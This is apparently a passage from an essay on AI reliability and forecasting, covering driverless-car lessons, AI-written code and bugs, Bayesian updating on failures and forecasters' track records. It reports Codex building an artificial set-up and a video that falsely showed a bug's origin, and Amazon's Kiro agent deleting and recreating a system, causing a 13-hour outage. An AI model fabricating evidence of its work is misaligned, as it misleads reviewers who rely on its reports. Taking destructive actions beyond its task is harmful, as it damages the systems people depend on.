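Patel suggested to Karpathy that driving is an unusually hard case because a car gets one attempt, can't undo a collision, and may kill someone, so it must be very reliable. Karpathy replied that serious software must also be very reliable. A single mistake in code can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let an AI model write a program for their own use and don't worry much about the details.

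Karpathy is right about a bank's payment system, but even there a programmer can run the code on test data, have somebody review it and release it to a few customers before it handles everybody's money. Engineers can simulate driving too, but on the road the car has to act within a fraction of a second. So the time driverless cars took is a reasonable guide to jobs in which an agent has to act immediately and can't reverse what it does, but a poor guide to work that people can check first.

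Patel's second objection was that self-driving engineers spent much of the decade teaching cars to see and to handle unfamiliar situations sensibly, whereas language models already have general knowledge. Giving a model a new job might then be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's expansion in 2026 supports the claim about cities. Karpathy doubted the claim about models, because they still have many gaps and nobody knows how much of their understanding will carry over to new jobs. His doubt is supported by the fact that driverless cars still misread closed lanes in construction zones after hundreds of millions of miles.

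The two men agreed about hardware. Somebody has to buy, charge and repair every additional robotaxi, and Karpathy said in 2025 that the service wasn't economical. He granted that work done entirely on computers is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Regulation also differs. California's DMV could take every Waymo car off the state's freeways with one order, while a company that wants to use an AI agent for its accounts generally doesn't need permission. Karpathy expects office work to have its own equivalents of the problems robotaxis face, such as insurance disputes, lawsuits and pranksters who put traffic cones on the cars.

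He also warned that remote staff who watch over driverless cars may help them more than passengers realise, though he admitted that he didn't know how Waymo handles this. If he is right, the cars have replaced less human work than the number of driverless miles suggests. AI agents could spread in the same way, with one employee supervising twenty of them.

Driving is easier than most office work in one respect, because it is a single task. Waymo could also begin with the sunny, wide streets of suburban Phoenix. Karpathy pointed out that software engineering is much broader. But companies can restrict their agents to the requests they handle dependably, just as Waymo restricted where its cars drove. This lets a service start years before the technology can do the whole job. Whether a forecast about "self-driving cars" or "automated office work" is right can therefore depend on how much of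 the job the forecaster had in mind.

### Why programs are still buggy

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If AI were good at programming, one might expect Anthropic's software to have almost no bugs.

Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, describes a bug he kept running into on Claude's website in March. The page displayed a text box before it had finished loading the customer's subscription details. When the details arrived about a second later, the page reset the box and deleted whatever the customer had typed. Orosz writes that this affected every paying customer on every visit. After his complaint spread online, Anthropic fixed the bug within three days.

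Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the website, which is likely, but nobody has shown that it wrote this bug. The bug is a timing error of the same general kind as the one behind Amazon's outage, and human programmers have always made such errors. Oddly, nobody caught it, though anyone who opened the page and started typing would have seen the problem.

Most of the software people use is also much older than AI coding. Suppose a company has 10 million lines of code and adds a million a year. If AI writes 80% of the new lines for a year, it will have written about 7% of the total. The other 93% will keep its old faults unless somebody finds and fixes them. The faulty pattern definition in CrowdStrike's program dated from February 2024, before coding agents were in general use. So it is too early to expect AI to have made much difference to everyday crashes at a bank or an airline. Anthropic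 can't use this explanation, because nearly all its products are new.

### Outages at Amazon

The best-documented problems with AI-written code at a large company occurred at Amazon. In March 2026, according to a Financial Times report recounted by Orosz, Amazon's online shop called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected many other systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. From then on, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any change they made with AI.

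Amazon's cloud business also had at least two incidents. In December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to work out their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Orosz blames the engineers, who seem to have given the agent far more access than it needed. He adds that AI agents can do damage in ways programmers don't expect until it has happened to them.

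These incidents show that AI-assisted changes can cause serious outages, but they don't show that such changes fail more often than others, because the reports don't give the number of AI-assisted changes that caused no trouble. If programmers make nearly three times as many changes and each is as likely to break something as before, a company will have nearly three times as many breakages. Its users would see that as declining quality, much as the Los Angeles crash counts make Waymo look more dangerous.

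### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, to nearly three times its previous level. It raised releases, the finished versions that users receive, by only 30%.

The gap makes sense if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a fraction *s* of the effort behind a release goes into writing code, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

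1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. The two findings would therefore be consistent if programmers spent a little over a third of their effort on writing code and the rest on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. Even infinitely fast coding would then speed up releases by only about 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and a release may now contain more than it used to. But it shows that a large rise in code could lead to only a small rise in finished software even if the code isn't bad.

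The programmer Dan Luu describes the same bottleneck in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. One person with AI agents can produce more code than ten people could review, so companies that insist on human review must either hold the code back or review it carelessly. Luu thinks they should rely on testing instead, a view he bases on ten years at Centaur, a small company that designed processors.

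Centaur didn't review code by default. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines running tests day and night. Around 80% of the machines generated new random tests, and the rest reran tests that had once found a bug. By Luu's estimate, testing took 55% of the company's effort, and fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. He says he has since used the method successfully on every kind of software that people told him it wouldn't work for. This is one engineer's experience, and a processor has an unusually exact specification, but it shows that a company can make dependable products without relying on careful human review.

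With AI, this kind of testing takes much less work. Luu reports that a model can set up fuzzing for a piece of software and that, on most projects, this finds real and often serious bugs within minutes. He has also set up a system that turns a customer's complaint into a proposed repair, which a person then checks. So far he knows of no false alarms among the repairs. He still writes that software seems to be worse than ever.

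### Models that test badly

Models test software poorly when nobody directs them. Everyone Luu talked to who cares about testing rates the tests that models write by default somewhere between worthless and slightly useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes them as just thorough enough "to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu found that most people who think models are excellent testers had done no testing before.

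AI coding tools can also produce false evidence. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it offered a plausible one and made a video that appeared to show the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. When Luu tried it himself, he found that Codex had built an artificial set-up to produce the failure. A hurried reviewer would probably have believed the video.

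Luu has heard that models test badly because AI companies have built few training exercises that reward good testing. If so, the weakness may not last, because a computer can check whether a test catches a known bug. Until then, the weakness matters more than it would in a human programmer. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, any quality the tests don't protect will quickly get worse.

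Where good tests already exist, AI can do large jobs very fast. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was ported to the programming language Rust with AI in 11 days. Human teams often need months or years for such a rewrite. But a port is close to an ideal case for AI, because the old program shows what the new one should do in every situation, while a new feature has no old program to compare it with. The speed of a port is also not a measure of how many new faults it contains, and some of them may take years to appear.

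### Speed over quality

The best explanation for the Claude website's problems is that Anthropic chose to move fast. Orosz notes that the company built Claude Cowork, an agent for office documents, in ten days, and that Microsoft took two or three months to respond with a similar product. He thinks releasing a slightly rough product and fixing it later made good business sense. Software companies were making the same choice long before AI.

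Employers also reward quantity. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that the company considers engineers' use of AI when judging their performance. Uber found that its heaviest AI users submit 52% more code changes than colleagues who use AI less, but didn't mention quality when it reported the results. An engineer in such a company has little reason to spend an afternoon fixing a bug if no manager will count the fix. Dax Raad, who founded the coding-agent company OpenCode, told his team that agents were lowering their standards for what they released and discouraging them from cleaning up old code.

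Weak models can't fully explain why software is still buggy, because models find and fix bugs very well when people use them for that, as Mozilla did with Firefox. When programming gets cheaper, a company can reduce bugs or add features, and most seem to have chosen features. Until customers start leaving over bugs, better models may well lead to more software that is about as buggy as before.

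## How much a record of failures should change a forecast

If companies use cheaper programming to add features instead of removing bugs, everyday programs will keep crashing whether advanced AI is two years away or fifty. An observation we would expect in both cases is only weak evidence for one over the other. We can use probability theory to calculate how much it should change a forecast.

### Evidence that fits both views

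The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose everyday software is 97% likely to be buggy if advanced AI is near and 99% likely if it is far off. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that bugs are normal either way. The ratio is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Someone who started with even odds that advanced AI is near should move to 0.98 to 1 after seeing buggy software, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 49.5%.

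A sceptic might think 97% is too high a probability for buggy software if advanced AI is near, because AI close to that level should already have cleaned up everyday software. Using 80% instead lowers the probability that advanced AI is near to about 45%. To lower it to 10%, the sceptic would have to believe that buggy software was only 11% likely if advanced AI was near. That would mean dependable apps come before advanced AI in nearly nine cases out of ten, even though much of the code in use is old and customers put up with bugs.

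It is also easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. Once we know that software is buggy, we expect more crashes in either case, so after the first of a hundred crashes, the other 99 add next to nothing. Applying the ratio of 0.98 to each of the hundred would wrongly reduce an even chance to 11.5%.

An observation is much more informative when the two sides expect different things. Suppose they disagree about whether agents will be dependable enough to work unsupervised by 2030, and the agents' failure rate then stays flat through the next three generations of models. Anyone who expects dependable agents by 2030 must expect failures to become rarer before then. A flat record might therefore be 10% likely if they are right and 50% likely if they are wrong (these numbers are invented too). The ratio of these likelihoods is 0.2, which lowers a 50% forecast of dependable agents by 2030 to 17%.

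The same flat record would be weaker evidence about capability, because a model can solve harder and harder problems once in ten tries without becoming more dependable. If a flat record were 40% likely when highly capable AI is near and 50% likely otherwise, it would lower a 50% forecast that such AI is near only to 44%. Although consistency barely improved in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the record so far isn't flat, because agents' repeated success on spreadsheet questions rose quickly.

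A failure counts against a forecast only if the forecaster expected something better. The *AI 2027* scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, yet it described the agents of mid-2025 as "in practice unreliable" and predicted many stories of comically bungled tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges this passage broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. Since the forecasters and their critics both expected bungled tasks in 2025, those failures have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a reader's confidence in the forecast.

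### Misleading failures and misleading successes

In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* cites this to show how far such products were from taking over people's jobs. People are more likely to write about, remember and repeat a failure like this than a routine success, such as an agent selecting the right value in two seconds.

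The number of such stories is a poor guide to the failure rate. An agent that handled 10 million tasks a day and failed at one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 failures a day. If failures became ten times rarer, there would still be 1,000 a day, enough to fill anyone's social media feed with screenshots.

People also keep repeating stories about models that have since been replaced. If time horizons double every four months, a model from a year ago had an eighth of the horizon of today's. People still bring up chatbots' famous miscounting of the letter r in "strawberry", although current models get it right. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although they are sometimes overconfident and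 can't open some web pages that people can. One of Newport's readers, who had agreed that agents were overhyped, changed his mind even faster when he saw OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on a home computer.

Successes mislead in a similar way when someone chooses which ones to show. If an agent completes a task on one attempt in ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one good video. With an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the company is almost certain to get one. A good video therefore favours the dependable agent by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14, which raises the probability that the agent is dependable from 50% to 53%. The video is strong evidence that the agent can do the task, but almost no evidence that it does so reliably.

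Record scores have the same problem, because a record is the best result among many models. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, each solving different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only about two.

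Benchmarks also tend to leave out messy work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems. The tasks give quick feedback and rarely require an agent to do several things at once, whereas AI researchers may work with millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't mean that AI can take over AI research.

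### What to compare AI with

Forecasters often start from how similar things went in the past. For AI, they could choose earlier software, automation or machine learning, and each leads to a very different starting estimate.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of refunds right and an airline wants 99.9%, so failures have to become 100 times rarer:

| Comparison | Assumed pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
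| Earlier software | Failures halve every six years, the pace at which Kurzweil thought programmers' productivity doubled | 40 years |
| Earlier automation | Two or three nines in five years, as Karpathy recalled from Tesla | 3.3 to 5 years |
| Earlier machine learning | Failures halve every four months, as the half-life model implies for short tasks if horizons double that fast | 2.2 years |

The first row applies Kurzweil's estimate to failures, although the estimate was about productivity. It still shows why someone who thinks of AI as just more software may dismiss a forecast that seems cautious to a machine-learning researcher.

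Ordinary software is a poor comparison for an AI model because developers improve models by training them. Driverless cars are a closer comparison for unsupervised agents, but agents are easier to copy, and people can more often check agents' work in advance. Earlier machine learning is the natural comparison for capability, although most of its record comes from tests that a computer can score.

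A record of failures depends on what people measured. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting contest with prize money. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and research papers, and these errors cancelled out across all the questions. Prieto doubted that some of the measures other than benchmarks had much to do with AI progress, since the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

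Expert surveys have a similarly mixed record. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts expected AI to explain its moves in a computer game by 2026, but it could do so in 2022. They correctly predicted that it would write high-school history essays in 2023. They expected it to produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 in 2026, and it had not done so when the magazine compiled the table.

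A forecaster can combine the comparisons, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the chance of reaching 99.9% within five years is 5% if AI behaves like earlier software, 50% if it behaves like earlier automation and 80% if it behaves like earlier machine learning. Weights of 20%, 40% and 40% give an overall chance of 53%, while weights of 60%, 20% and 20% give 29%. If someone has measured an agent's failures on the job itself, extrapolating that trend is a better starting point than debating the weights.

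### Capability forecasts were mostly too slow

In 2022 a large forecasting tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about risks to humanity, with some shorter-term questions included. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had thought the actual AI results unlikely:

| What happened | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
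|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

More recent forecasts were better. Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people, mostly with some experience in AI, predicted where things would stand at the end of 2025:

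| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

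Half of these people thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Yet the group overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that some of the benchmark's test cases are faulty and reject correct answers, which may partly explain the overestimate.

Experts have continued to underestimate progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete at 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

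*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress, at least in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions in early 2026, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and predicted that a rapid takeoff would begin about 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

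The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The project also graded its own work, but it published the figures so that others could check them.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that, if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was right, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In the earlier grading, AI's contribution to research had been behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. So progress can be judged behind a forecast and then ahead of it within a year, partly because forecasters revise their estimate of the starting point.

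Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd concluded that he too had underestimated the pace, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

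### Deployment forecasts missed in both directions

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Marc Benioff of Salesforce expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. At the end of the year, Newport concluded that none of this had happened. Programmers had useful agents, but nobody had produced an equivalent for most other jobs.

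Companies made the same kind of mistake about driverless cars, and they have a reason to promise early dates. But forecasters with nothing to sell also overestimate how quickly a technology will spread. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Both technologies are imperfect comparisons for AI agents because they need expensive equipment, while agents mostly use the same equipment as existing chatbots.

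Revenue is the main evidence on the other side. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was nearly twice the median forecast. Some of the error came from the survey's baseline, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But even from a later baseline of $6.4 billion, tripling in a year would have given only $19.2 billion.

People clearly found AI useful much sooner than most forecasters had expected. Revenue doesn't show that they trusted it to work alone, because a programmer will pay for an assistant whose work needs checking. *AI 2027* got this distinction about right, predicting that general-purpose agents would struggle to find users in 2025 while specialised coding agents began to change programming. By September 2025, the coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

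### How little the record can settle

These results are weaker evidence than they seem because many of them have the same cause. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, so a person who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

If we treat the four outcomes as independent and multiply their probabilities, experts gave them a combined chance of about 1 in 500 and superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. The likelihood ratio would then favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If we treat the four as a single surprise, the average probabilities of 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters give a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1. Over all 38 resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

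Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had practically no correlation with people's views on risks to humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This makes sense because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what AI with those scores could do in an office.

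Other scorecards are no more decisive. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is a respectable record, but the predictions cover too many different subjects to settle how fast AI is advancing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major claims of an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three as on track and one as wrong, and gives no verdict on four.

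A revised forecast has not necessarily failed. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) collects predictions from the public on a forecasting website. The median was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 3 September 2027 at a later reading. The site's forecast for a more demanding "general" AI system moved from July 2032 to November 2030. The medians could move before either system existed, so the changes show what forecasters thought, not whether they were right.

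Many forecasters moved in step with Metaculus. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. People who respond to the same news make the same mistakes, so a dozen similar forecasts may provide little more evidence than one or two.

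### How large should the discount be?

Everyday crashes justify lowering a 50% capability forecast by about half a percentage point. Agent failures justify little more when the forecast is about what a system can do at least once. Forecasters have underestimated capability more often than they have overestimated it, so one could even argue for moving some dates earlier. A larger reduction makes sense for tasks that take days, because an agent has to avoid or repair many errors to finish one. It also makes sense for abilities that nobody has measured, where the forecaster may be relying on a few selected demonstrations.

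Failures matter much more for deployment forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that agents will handle a bank's customer service unsupervised by the end of 2028, then learns that the best agent fails almost half the tasks in a test of that work. If that result was 60% likely if the forecast was on course and 90% likely if it wasn't, the chance falls to 40%. The reduction should be larger if mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, or if the forecast comes from a company with something to sell. Even doubling or tripling the wait that companies forecast for driverless cars would often have left it too short.

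However, a forecast that already allows for these failures needs no second discount. The discount should be small if the forecast only requires agents to handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person.

Impact forecasts are the hardest to adjust, because they depend on both how well AI works and how people use it. Measurements of its effect on research conflict even for the recent past. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that it doubled their coding speed, though AI research also involves waiting for experiments to run. The trial is a reason for a larger discount, since a tool that seems fast can create extra work. A forecast that requires whole professions to reorganise around AI also needs a larger discount.

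AI can have a large effect while people still check everything it does, as the growth in revenue suggests. If checking takes less work in future, that effect could come as soon as forecast even if the agents remain unreliable.
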